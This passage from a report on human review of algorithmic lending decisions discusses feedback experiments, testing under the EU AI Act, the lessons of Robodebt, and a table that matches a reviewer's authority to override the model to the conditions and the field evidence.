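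Walter also wanted the tests to include feedback on past decisions. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average. Feedback helped more people notice the bias and also improved their decisions. He expects feedback to work best when the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same, which is hard to achieve for a lender that regularly updates its model.

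An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and calls for randomised trials as part of the Act's conformity assessments, the checks that a high-risk system must pass. It also argues that organisations shouldn't use a system in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. Whether to reduce reviewers' latitude or stop using the system depends on the algorithm. If reviewers make a fair and accurate credit model worse, the lender should reduce their latitude, but removing reviewers who don't correct a discriminatory model leaves the discrimination in place.

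Before a system goes on sale, the provider can test whether people understand the screen and can spot planted errors, but it also can't reproduce a particular bank's bonuses, caseloads or managers. The Robodebt staff in Australia would probably have passed such a test, because their managers' targets were what undermined their reviews. The bank therefore has to run its own test with its own officers, and repeat it when the model or the officers' pay changes.

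### Matching latitude to conditions

The table matches conditions to degrees of latitude. In several rows, the field evidence supports the diagnosis better than the recommended latitude, because few field experiments compared different degrees of latitude.

| Condition | Suitable latitude | Field evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has specific facts that the model lacks | Full authority, with a written reason | Yes, from new car parts and from trade credit to private companies without social media |
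| The reviewer has a detailed file and the model's rationale | Full authority, used selectively | Yes, from two loan experiments |
| The model's data may be faulty, and the reviewer can see the original records | Full authority | Yes, from the child welfare hotline |
| The reviewer sees only the facts the model has already used | None, or confirmation only | Partly: overrides on older car parts lowered profit, but the other evidence comes from experiments outside normal work |
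| Pay or competition rewards approvals | Limited adjustment, or independent second approval | For the problem, from car loans and the Zhejiang records, but not for the remedy |
| The reviewer can separate cases that look alike to the model, but is no more accurate overall | Her rating becomes an input to the score | No, only benchmark data such as the X-rays |
| The reviewer's record is too short to judge | Current latitude, plus a random sample of algorithm-only approvals | No, this follows from the arithmetic |
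| An applicant contests a rejection | Full authority for the person who hears the case | No, this rests on legal and ethical arguments |
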